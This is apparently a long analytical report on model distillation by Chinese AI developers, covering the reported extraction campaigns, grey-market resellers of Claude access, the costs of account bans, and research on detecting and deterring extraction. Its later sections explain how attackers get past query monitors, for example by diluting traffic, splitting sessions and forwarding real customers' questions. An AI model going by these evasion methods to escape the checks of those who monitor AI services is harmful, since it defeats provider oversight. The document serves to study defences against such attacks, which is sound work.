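Lambert judged that DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had run the operation without most of the company knowing. He took the other two campaigns more seriously. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable. MiniMax collected around that much, which he thought was enough to "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

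Small amounts of the right data can also matter. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on examples from its own models, about three-quarters of which were reasoning samples. Epoch AI noted that this modest set was enough to turn a base model, one fresh from pre-training, into a competent reasoner. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would therefore be more useful if most contained good reasoning traces than if most were grades, but Anthropic did not publish the proportions.

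### How much distillation improves a model

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller models on R1's outputs and published their scores. These models started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Epoch AI compared them on two mathematics tests, AIME and the easier MATH, and on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
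|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Even the largest student is only about a twentieth of R1's full size, but it came within three points of R1 on MATH and within ten on GPQA. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME.

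Epoch AI also estimated how much computing power distillation saves. Distillation cut the pre-training a model needed at least a hundredfold on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. This gap suggests that the result depends heavily on what the test measures, so Epoch AI also looked for evidence about general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only one part of its method. People preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from it, in only about 56 per cent of head-to-head votes.

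From this, Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation might let a developer approach the leading models' general abilities with several times less computing power. It doubted that distillation could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power. It estimated that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI also warned that distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

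Distillation also covers only part of the training process. During reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts at problems. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, which the student's developer has to pay for. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that distillation mainly gives a model a start in an unfamiliar field, such as research-level physics, before a long period of reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to contribute a smaller share of the final result as developers use more reinforcement learning.

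He added that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams building open reasoning models have struggled to improve their results by switching to the most capable teachers, and a smaller model has often worked better. If that holds generally, blocking access to the newest American model would hinder a distiller less than the model's developer might hope. However, MiniMax evidently valued the newest Claude, since it switched to it within a day.

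### Disagreement about the overall effect

Anthropic asserts in its February post that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. CNAS supports this mainly by inference, arguing that the companies are technically skilled and face fierce competition, so running such large campaigns without benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and points out that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped.

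This is good evidence that the companies found distillation useful, but a company will pay for a modest benefit if the price is low. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, from the newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects), also disputes the point about the data industry. It argues that the data business is easy to enter, so Chinese firms would meet the demand if distillation stopped. It expects a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for big technology companies with plenty of their own data. The Alibaba case does not fit this well, because the largest campaign Anthropic has reported came from one of China's biggest technology companies.

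Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and described their engineers as innovative. She also warned that focusing on distillation could draw attention away from hacking and disloyal insiders, which put a model's weights at risk. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) accepts that training on leading models' outputs is a very efficient way to begin teaching a model to reason, but thinks the overall effect of distillation is oversold.

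A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS acknowledges that no outside analyst has the model, its training data or the distilled data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because they distilled those skills or because their developers put limited resources into the most useful subjects.

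Distillation on the scale of the MiniMax or Alibaba campaigns could plausibly save a developer a good deal of work on particular skills, but no public evidence shows that Chinese progress would stall without it. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude are too few to explain much of its progress. If DeepSeek did gain a lot from American models, it would have to have done so through OpenAI's models or through campaigns that nobody has measured.

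### Denials and countercharges

Before the 2026 accusations, DeepSeek said in a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that the training data for V3-Base, the model underlying R1, consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. The statement covers only pre-training, which produced V3-Base, while most of the distillation Anthropic alleged would serve post-training.

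NDTV reported a new accusation from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop its Kimi K3 model. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* adds that Moonshot had allegedly built an internal platform for the purpose. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in July, said that the United States was threatening companies on the basis of allegations alone, and promised to retaliate against any sanctions. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry also called distillation a widespread practice in both countries, which is compatible with its denial but makes the denial less reassuring.

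The dates give some reason to doubt the accusation about Kimi K3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Fable was unavailable for part of that time. Lambert concluded that Fable was probably not a teacher for Kimi K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers in those weeks without having time to use them much.

In September, US security agencies repeated the charge against Moonshot and five other companies in an advisory, which China's foreign ministry dismissed as unfounded. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that the ministry did not address any of the claims about individual companies.

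Other critics point to the accusers' own conduct. American developers trained their models on huge amounts of internet text, much of it without asking its authors, and Just Security concedes that any serious case against distillation must answer this objection. When Anthropic accused Alibaba, it was defending lawsuits from music publishers. One of them, filed in January 2026, covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion for the alleged use of lyrics to train Claude. Anthropic says this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The distillers' position differs because they used false accounts and broke terms of service, but the publishers, like Anthropic, complain that a company trained a model on their work without permission.

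Developers have also applied their own rules unevenly. According to Lambert, academics and small American developers worried about the ban on building competing models until it became clear that nobody was enforcing it against them.

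## The market in resold access

Distillers regularly lose accounts but continue distilling. Anthropic found that the three laboratories it accused in February got their access from resellers, which US security agencies call "transfer stations". When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it with another.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI serves customers in China, but many people there want their models. Resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, as well as AI laboratories, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell Claude to Chinese customers. CNAS found that the most popular seller of Claude access had completed over 50,000 transactions.

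Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Team Cymru for servers that pass customers' requests on to US models. The company confirmed 10,867 of them from eight days of data, and the count later exceeded 80,000. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so if the largest host expelled every reseller, almost nine-tenths of those servers would still be running.

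Resold access is also cheap. Qian found sellers charging one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Resellers collect the free credit that new accounts receive, buy other people's unused allowances, misuse corporate and educational discounts, and divide one $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, so their tokens cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian could not establish how common this is.

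Few businesses do all of this themselves. Some register accounts in bulk and others supply phone numbers or payment cards. If a provider shuts down one reseller, the reseller's suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a committee of the US House of Representatives found that American laboratories tightened their controls after DeepSeek's distillation, but Chinese users and companies kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad.

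### Who can see what

CNAS sorts the clues that might expose a distiller into four kinds: the prompt, the identity behind the account, the request's network origin, and the pattern of behaviour over time. Each company that handles a request sees a different subset of these clues.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company in Beijing wants Claude's answer to a programming problem. The engineer's software sends the request to a reseller, which the company pays in yuan. A reseller that forwards requests can read the prompt and the answer, and it knows the customer's payment details, internet address and earlier requests. It could identify a distiller more easily than anyone else, but customers pay it to hide this information. (Some resellers only supply a login or a network connection, and see much less.)

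The reseller then sends the request through one of its own accounts. From here on, other companies see the account's registered owner and the reseller's internet address. Distillers' systems also automatically remove metadata, according to SecureWorld's summary of the US agencies' September advisory. Anthropic had used metadata to trace accounts to particular researchers, which may be harder in future.

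Next, the request may go through a commercial routing service. Many legitimate developers use one to reach several companies' models through a single connection. The service can send requests under its own credentials, which hides the customer from the company running the model. It can also split a campaign among several companies, so that each sees only a fragment. The routing service has the records that would connect the fragments, but CNAS notes that it has no obligation to share them. One service lets customers limit themselves to models whose owners permit distillation, but an attacker can leave that setting off. Distillers can also run free routing software on their own machines, in which case no outside company has the records.

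Finally, the request reaches the model, which may run on the developer's own servers or on a cloud platform such as Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's. When someone uses Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may see little or none of the request. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their prompts or the model's answers with the developer. This protects confidential data from hospitals and banks, but it also helps distillers avoid detection. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule partly addresses this problem for Fable and Mythos.

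Cloud companies also have less reason to look for distillation. Their business doesn't depend on any one model staying ahead, and they sell access to open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot as well.

| Who handles the request | Prompt | Identity | Network origin | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Visible | The real customer | The customer's address | Everything the customer sends through this reseller |
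| Routing service | Visible | The reseller | The reseller's address | Its own traffic, across several models |
| Cloud platform | Visible, but privacy promises limit its use | The account holder | The last intermediary's address | Traffic on its own platform |
| Developer, through its own API | Visible | The account holder | The last intermediary's address | Traffic on its own API |
| Developer, when a cloud platform runs the model | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

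Intermediaries can't hide the prompt, because the model needs it to produce an answer. But a reseller can spread thousands of related prompts across its accounts.

### Extraction mixed with ordinary use

Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. At the Alibaba campaign's average of about 26 requests per account per day, 20,000 accounts could send over half a million requests a day without any one account looking unusually busy.

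A provider can close a reseller's account without proving distillation, because resale already breaks its terms. But resellers can be hard to identify, because a company with many employees, or a legitimate routing service, also sends varied requests from many people through one account.

24tv.ua's *Афера десятилетия*, a Ukrainian news report on Anthropic's findings, describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek went further in mid-2026 by using their own customers' questions. Moonshot forwarded the questions to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts and passed Claude's answers back to customers, who thought they were using a Chinese model. It rerouted almost 300,000 customer sessions in ten days in July, and more than 23 million requests between May and July. DeepSeek rerouted more than 12 million requests in two weeks of July, about 80 times the number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

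A filter that looks for repetitive, machine-written prompts would probably miss this traffic, because customers wrote the questions for their own purposes. Some of them had submitted passwords, financial reports and company source code, and this material went to an American company without their knowledge.

Traffic volumes are hard to interpret too. Team Cymru found 17 relay servers that sent about 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes back. Large-scale automated querying could produce this ratio, but so could ordinary programming, because a coding assistant often resends the earlier conversation and the code at every step. The researchers could not read the prompts, so they could not tell whether anyone was distilling Claude.

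### Recorded conversations

A reseller that forwards requests can keep a copy of every question and answer and sell the collection as training data to a buyer who never queries the model. Conversations with coding assistants are especially useful for training because they contain long tasks and the code involved, and often show whether the result worked.

The size of this trade is uncertain because public estimates of its volume and prices are lacking. Several Chinese developers told Qian that cheap access mainly serves to attract customers and that the real profit comes from the logs. She could not verify that resellers systematically collect and sell them, but she found several collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear source, on a public site for sharing datasets. Anthropic's finding that resellers are among the sellers is further evidence that the trade exists.

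Log buyers can't choose the questions, and the logs may not come from the model they paid for. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and compared their outputs with the official versions'. Eleven of the 24 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's API, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers.

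These tests can't prove which model a reseller used, and three resellers may not represent the whole market. Still, a distiller who pays for access to Claude could end up training on answers from a weaker model. A well-equipped laboratory could run similar tests, but it would have to repeat them because a reseller can switch models at any time.

### What a ban costs

CNAS found a large reseller that lists a "ban cost" alongside its other operating expenses. The company claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. Its business can survive bans as long as each account earns enough before the provider closes it. Adding the token price to the earlier formula for false accounts gives the reseller's cost:

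cost per million tokens = token price + (account cost ÷ millions of tokens before the ban)

The account cost covers everything the reseller must buy again after a ban, such as an identity, a phone number and a payment card. If this comes to $20, the ban adds $0.40 per million tokens when the account yields 50 million tokens, but $20 per million when it yields only 1 million. The table compares this account with one that costs $50. All prices are illustrative.

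| Tokens before the ban | Added cost per million, $20 account | Added cost per million, $50 account |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $0.40 | $1 |
| 10 million | $2 | $5 |
| 1 million | $20 | $50 |

The February campaigns come closest to the middle row. They averaged about 670 exchanges per account, or 7 to 17 million tokens if each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes. A $20 account would have added $1.20 to $3 per million tokens.

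Whether a reseller can afford this depends on its profit margin. Suppose the official price of a model is $10 per million tokens and a reseller pays $2. If each account costs another $20, the reseller can undercut the official price only when an account yields more than 2.5 million tokens. At lower yields, customers who can buy directly from the provider have no financial reason to use the reseller. A Chinese laboratory can't buy Claude directly, so it may keep paying as long as the data is worth more to it than the higher price.

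Halving the number of tokens an account yields has the same effect as doubling the account's cost. But a provider that bans accounts sooner has to act on less evidence, so it will close more honest customers' accounts by mistake. Bans affect the trade in recorded conversations only indirectly. If resold access becomes more expensive, fewer people will use it and resellers will have fewer conversations to record.

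### Identity and payment checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian says no major consumer AI service had gone this far. Resellers' suppliers can use AI to forge documents and faces, or pay people in poorer countries to complete the check. Qian's best comparison for the price of paying someone is Worldcoin, which identifies people by scanning their irises. Black-market sellers offered scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30.

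If a verified identity cost another $30, a $20 account would cost $50 in total. The identity would add only 60 cents per million tokens if the account was banned after 50 million tokens, but $30 if it was banned after 1 million. Identity checks are therefore much more effective when bans are fast. A $30 identity would also make it pointless to open accounts just to collect free credit, which Qian puts at $5 each. However, Anthropic checks only selected users, and a thief with a real customer's API key can avoid the check.

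Honest users bear some of the burden, since they have to hand over their documents and a picture of their face. People who sell their identities can suffer more. Qian warns that criminals could reuse the sellers' faces to open fraudulent bank accounts and leave the sellers with the legal consequences.

Anthropic also requires a foreign credit card and a matching billing address. The reseller's suppliers provide these, while the real customer pays the reseller through a Chinese payment app. Cryptocurrency is another way to pay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) describes how it helps the market operate. Chainalysis sells software for tracing such payments, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

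Payment checks are more useful for connecting accounts than for keeping people out. Shared payment methods helped Anthropic recognise DeepSeek's accounts as one operation. A reseller can avoid this by using a different card for each account, but that makes every replacement account more expensive.

### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Lawsuits can threaten the people behind the accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified members of a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) explains that the group collected customers' login details that had leaked onto public websites, used them to enter AI services, and resold the access. Buyers used it to make sexual images of celebrities, among other things. The group's business resembled that of the resellers who serve distillers, though the case did not involve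 distillation.

A federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Members began to blame one another, and several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

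Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that an American court has authority over the foreign defendants because they used American infrastructure. Their web addresses depended on companies in Virginia, and they sent images through an Amazon server there. Microsoft relied on laws against computer intrusion, the circumvention of copyright protections, trademark violations and racketeering.

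In the cost model, a seized website is a one-off expense that the reseller can spread over all its sales. For a reseller that sold a trillion tokens, a hypothetical loss of $100,000 would add only 10 cents to the cost of each million. The threat of prison may deter resellers more than the financial loss, at least where the police will act. But CNAS points out that resellers often operate where enforcement is weak and can reopen under another name. It can also be hard to know whom to sue. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resale services they examined. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the team reported its results, so customers are used to moving between sellers.

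Microsoft could also accuse Storm-2139 of stealing keys from Microsoft's customers. A reseller that splits subscriptions it paid for breaks the provider's terms, but that is a weaker basis for a criminal case unless the reseller also used false identities or stolen cards.

Commentators disagree about how much governments can achieve. Feldman argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Washington has the tools to pursue the resellers. Uren argues in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that anything short of an outright ban on the models is likely to have limited effect, because ordinary customers finance the market and it is too lucrative. He thinks action against the AI companies that use the data is a more promising deterrent, but doubts that the US government will risk its relations with China by taking it.

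## Detecting extraction in query traffic and raising its price

To ban accounts quickly, a provider has to recognise extraction early. When attackers hide their payment details and metadata, the provider can still examine their requests. But the Frontier Model Forum notes that every common distillation method also has harmless uses, so a provider can seldom tell much from a single request.

### How weak evidence adds up

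Suppose a certain kind of question is slightly more likely to come from a distiller than from an ordinary customer, by a ratio of 1.1 to 1. One such question is almost worthless as evidence. But the ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so a hundred of these questions from one account favour extraction by

1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 to 1

How suspicious the provider should be also depends on how common distillers are. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the rule, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

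odds after the evidence = ratio from the evidence × odds before it

If one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, the odds start at 1 to 9,999. A hundred questions raise them to about 1.4 to 1, or a 58 per cent chance. Two hundred questions raise them to about 19,000 to 1.

Adding up evidence across questions only works if the questions are independent. A student working through a textbook sends a hundred similar questions for a single reason, and counting each one as new evidence would greatly overstate the likelihood that the student is extracting the model.

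The questions must also have a common source. If a hundred unlinked accounts send one question each, each account is barely more suspicious than average. The provider can't pick the hundred most suspicious accounts out of millions and multiply their ratios, because a large service will always have a hundred such accounts by chance.

An attacker can also make each question less revealing. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If a distiller is 1.1 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each question, that many exchanges is far more than enough to expose the distiller. If the ratio is 1.01, there is only about a 7 per cent chance that the account belongs to a distiller.

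### PRADA

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector that looks for patterns in the queries each client sends to an image classifier. Attackers at the time often had few real pictures, so they made more by altering the ones they had in small, fixed steps. For each new picture, the detector measures the distance to the most similar earlier picture that the model placed in the same category. An ordinary client's distances form roughly a bell curve, but the fixed steps produce spikes. Once a client has sent about 100 pictures, the detector raises an alarm if the distances depart too far from a bell curve.

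On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a model that recognises traffic signs, a setting sensitive enough to catch every attack also raised many false alarms on simulated queries from a self-driving car, which sends several similar pictures of a sign as it approaches.

*PRADA* estimated that an attacker could hide the spikes by adding three to ten dummy queries for every useful one. It also acknowledged that an attacker could avoid detection by using enough separate clients, because the detector examines each client alone. *D-ADD* (2025) showed that PRADA also does not reliably detect attackers who send ordinary photographs instead of altered ones. Distillers of language models can likewise send ordinary text.

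### The "embarrassingly simple" detector

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) checks whether the requests in a window of traffic, taken together, differ in meaning from normal traffic. The window usually holds 1,500 requests, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or the entire service.

A small language model converts each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings end up close together. The detector then compares the window with a sample of past traffic, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

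MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the normal sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. If the window contains only normal traffic, the average similarities within the window, within the normal sample and between the two are about equal, so the score is close to zero. If those averages are instead 0.40, 0.30 and 0.28, the score is 0.40 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.28) = 0.14.

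To set the threshold, the team compared samples of normal traffic with one another 1,000 times and took the score that only 5 per cent of the comparisons exceeded. They needed no examples of attacks. The detector compares each new window with 20 normal samples and averages the scores, which reduced false alarms from 5.3 per cent of normal windows with one sample to 0.3 per cent with 20.

The team tested 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions and text based on Wikipedia. The normal queries came from sources such as chatbot logs, news articles and film reviews. The table compares MMD with two of the six older methods the team adapted for the same test. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries are from the centre of normal traffic.

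| Detector | Normal windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted attacks, but it also flagged one in seven normal windows. In its original form, PRADA did not distinguish attackers from normal users on text, raising alarms for 49.0 per cent of attackers and 51.6 per cent of normal users.

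Attacks diluted with normal traffic are hard to detect because the score is proportional to the square of the attacker's share of the window. If 10 per cent of a window comes from the attack, the example score of 0.14 falls to 0.0014. At 5 per cent it falls to 0.00035. Larger windows help because they reduce random variation. In a test on five of the combinations with 5 per cent attack traffic, the detector caught 1.2 per cent of windows of 100 requests and 74.4 per cent of windows of 1,500.

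Even 5 per cent is a large share of traffic for a real campaign. The operation that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba sent about 640,000 requests a day, which would be 5 per cent of the traffic on a service that handled about 13 million requests a day. A service with hundreds of millions of users probably handles far more. MMD doesn't require the provider to know which accounts belong together, but it does require a window in which the attacker's requests are concentrated. On a large service, the provider would have to find that window by grouping accounts in some other way.

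Liu and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who chose queries that resembled normal traffic. On film reviews, this reduced detection at 5 per cent attack traffic from 84 to 70 per cent, but also the copied model's accuracy from 76 to 67 per cent. The detector still caught every window with at least 10 per cent attack traffic. The team warns that more determined attackers could do better.

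A more serious problem arises if the "normal" sample already contains attack queries, as it could for a provider whose past traffic includes undiscovered campaigns. When attack queries made up 1 per cent of the sample, detection fell by about half for traffic that was 5 per cent attack queries. When they made up 5 per cent of the sample, the detector flagged 62.7 per cent of normal windows.

### Tests on real conversations

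The detector's false alarm rate did not stay low on real chatbot traffic, which changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested several detectors on about a million messages people had sent to a chatbot. Khilar set MMD to raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of weeks, but it did so in 11.6 per cent. It caught simulated extraction campaigns based on a set of maths problems in 60 per cent of weeks.

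Khilar's own monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics differ from normal traffic in the same way, even if no single account stands out. On later data not used in its design, it caught simple 50-account campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. When the attackers mixed in ordinary questions, the best version caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks.

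The main obstacle is that honest users also act alike. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company may send similar requests from several accounts. When Khilar simulated customers running a maths benchmark from 3 or 10 accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in about 80 per cent of weeks.

The simulated attackers also controlled between 14 and 50 per cent of the accounts in each window. When they controlled 2.5 per cent or less, no detector caught enough extraction to be useful without raising too many false alarms. Campaigns that forward real customers' questions, as Moonshot and DeepSeek reportedly did in 2026, may be impossible to detect from the questions alone.

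Campaigns that avoided detection were less useful to the attackers. Khilar trained a small student model on the data from each campaign, and the campaigns that escaped every detector gave at most 42 per cent of the improvement from an easily detected one.

### Finding the rest of a campaign

Once a provider has identified some of a campaign's accounts, the timing of requests can reveal others. Khilar's *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the example of eight programs that share 40 accounts and always take the next account on a list. At most eight accounts are busy at once, and the activity moves down the list, a pattern that independent customers would not produce.

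Khilar tested several ways of sharing accounts. The method started with 20 per cent of a group's accounts and ranked all the others by how closely their timing matched that of the starting accounts. Within 20 minutes, it ranked an account from the group above an unrelated one 92 to 100 per cent of the time. Attackers can avoid this by giving each program its own account, but where the provider set tight limits on each account, this reduced the number of requests they could send to 55 to 61 per cent of what they could otherwise send.

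Timing shows that accounts share software. But a company that divides its work among several accounts produces the same patterns as a distiller, so the provider needs other evidence that the accounts are being used for distillation.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if extraction is rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, and its classifier catches 90 per cent of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of ordinary ones. (Anthropic reports a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for the classifiers it uses.)

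| Extraction as a share of traffic | Extraction requests flagged | Ordinary requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900,000 | 99,000 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 90,000 | 99,900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. Almost all the traffic is ordinary, so the number of false flags barely changes, but the number of correct flags falls with the amount of extraction. For 90 per cent of flags to be correct in the bottom row, the provider would need a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, a hundred times lower than the classifier's.

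Stefan Axelsson made the same point about detecting computer intrusions in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem persisted two decades later. Most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false-positive rates of around 1 per cent, and very few got as low as 0.1 per cent.

Banning an account after one flag would be especially unfair to heavy users. If each ordinary request has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false flag, a customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

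A provider can make its flags much more reliable by checking flagged requests against a different kind of evidence, such as payment details. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the share of correct flags in the bottom row rises from 8 to about 99 per cent. A second classifier that also read the prompts would help less, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes as the first.

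### Proof of work

A provider that isn't certain enough to ban an account can make extraction more expensive instead. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence in which the customer's computer must solve a puzzle before it can read the model's answer. The computer tries different strings until a standard hash function turns one of them into a binary number that starts with a set number of zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average work, but the provider can check the solution by running the function once.

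The puzzles become harder as a customer extracts more information. The defence estimates how much has been extracted by training up to 250 models on parts of the provider's data and measuring how much they disagree about each query. Unusual queries cause more disagreement, so they lead to harder puzzles.

On the handwritten digits model, the puzzles increased the time for an ordinary customer's 10,000 queries from 74 seconds to 84. An attacker who sent the same number of unrelated photographs needed almost six hours. But an attacker with real pictures of digits needed only 67 seconds for 8,000 queries, up from 59, and got a copy that was 99.5 per cent accurate. Because the puzzles penalise unusual queries, they slow a distiller with realistic ones little more than anyone else.

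The running total also works only if the provider can recognise a returning customer, since a new account starts from zero. The team suggested pricing each query separately, whichever account sends it, but left that for future work. This would stop attackers from gaining by opening new accounts, but realistic queries would still help them.

### Adding noise to scores

Some APIs return a score for every possible answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add random noise to these scores, but only for accounts that another detector has flagged. The provider decides how much accuracy to leave a flagged account, for example 75 per cent of the normal level, and Caliber calculates the noise required. Because models use different scales, it measures the noise against the typical gap S between a model's two highest scores:

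noise variance = v × S²

Here v is the strength of the noise. Across more than thirty combinations of models and datasets, the resulting accuracy was usually within about 1 per cent of the target.

To test the effect on copying, the team used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and trained three smaller versions on its scores on 12,042 multiple-choice questions.

| Student | Accuracy before distillation | After distillation from normal scores | After distillation from noisy scores (75% setting) |
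|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 44.1% | 51.1% | 46.4% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 62.1% | 58.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64.2% | 67.8% | 62.9% |

The two larger students gained nothing from the noisy scores. An attacker can reduce the noise by asking the same question M times and averaging the scores, which divides the noise variance by M. In a separate test on images, 16 repeats raised the student's accuracy from 50.0 to 60.4 per cent, almost the level it reached without the defence. The provider can prevent this by giving the same noisy scores whenever a question is repeated, in which case the attacker has to vary the questions slightly.

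Caliber has little bearing on the chatbot campaigns of 2026, because the distillers collected text rather than scores. The team has not yet extended it to free-form text, and on APIs that return only a single answer, it can work only by making some answers wrong. It also requires the provider to keep track of the attacker, who can get clean scores by switching to an unflagged account.

The team argues that providers can flag accounts more readily if the penalty is noise rather than a ban. That is true for each customer, but when only 8 per cent of flags are correct, most of the customers who receive worse answers will be innocent. Customers who use the full scores will notice the noise sooner than those who only read the top answer.

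### The knowledge honeypot

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence meant to waste an attacker's queries instead of blocking them. It targets attackers who choose each new question from topics mentioned in earlier answers. Dai and Dong prepared 1,500 topics each in medicine, finance and law whose answers are factually correct but of almost no use to a student model, such as the ancient theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Each answer mentions three other topics from the collection, so an attacker who follows one up finds more of them. Building the collection cost about $5 per field.

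A suspicion score rises when a question is long, contains words such as "define" or "explain", or comes late in a long session. Once the score passes a threshold, the system adds a sentence to each answer that mentions one of the prepared topics.

The team tested the defence with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the teacher, a small Llama model as the student, and 500 queries. On average, the student's agreement with the teacher fell from 44.0 to 37.8 per cent of test questions, with drops ranging from 2.7 percentage points on a financial test to 8.2 on a medical one. The system flagged none of the 8,242 ordinary questions the team tried.

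However, the detection results do not fit the published formula. With the stated settings, the suspicion score can't exceed 0.85, yet the paper reports an average of 0.86 for attackers. The score also can't pass the threshold of 0.6 until about the 72nd question of a 500-query attack, but the paper reports detection at the fifth. By the same formula, an honest user who asks long "explain" questions would cross the threshold after about 70 of them in one session. That user would still get a correct answer, but with an irrelevant sentence attached.

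The defence also assumes that an attacker's queries stay in one session. When the attacker split the 500 queries across 20 sessions, the drop in agreement shrank to 1.1 points, within the margin of error. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across a customer's sessions, but a distiller with thousands of accounts could get around that too.

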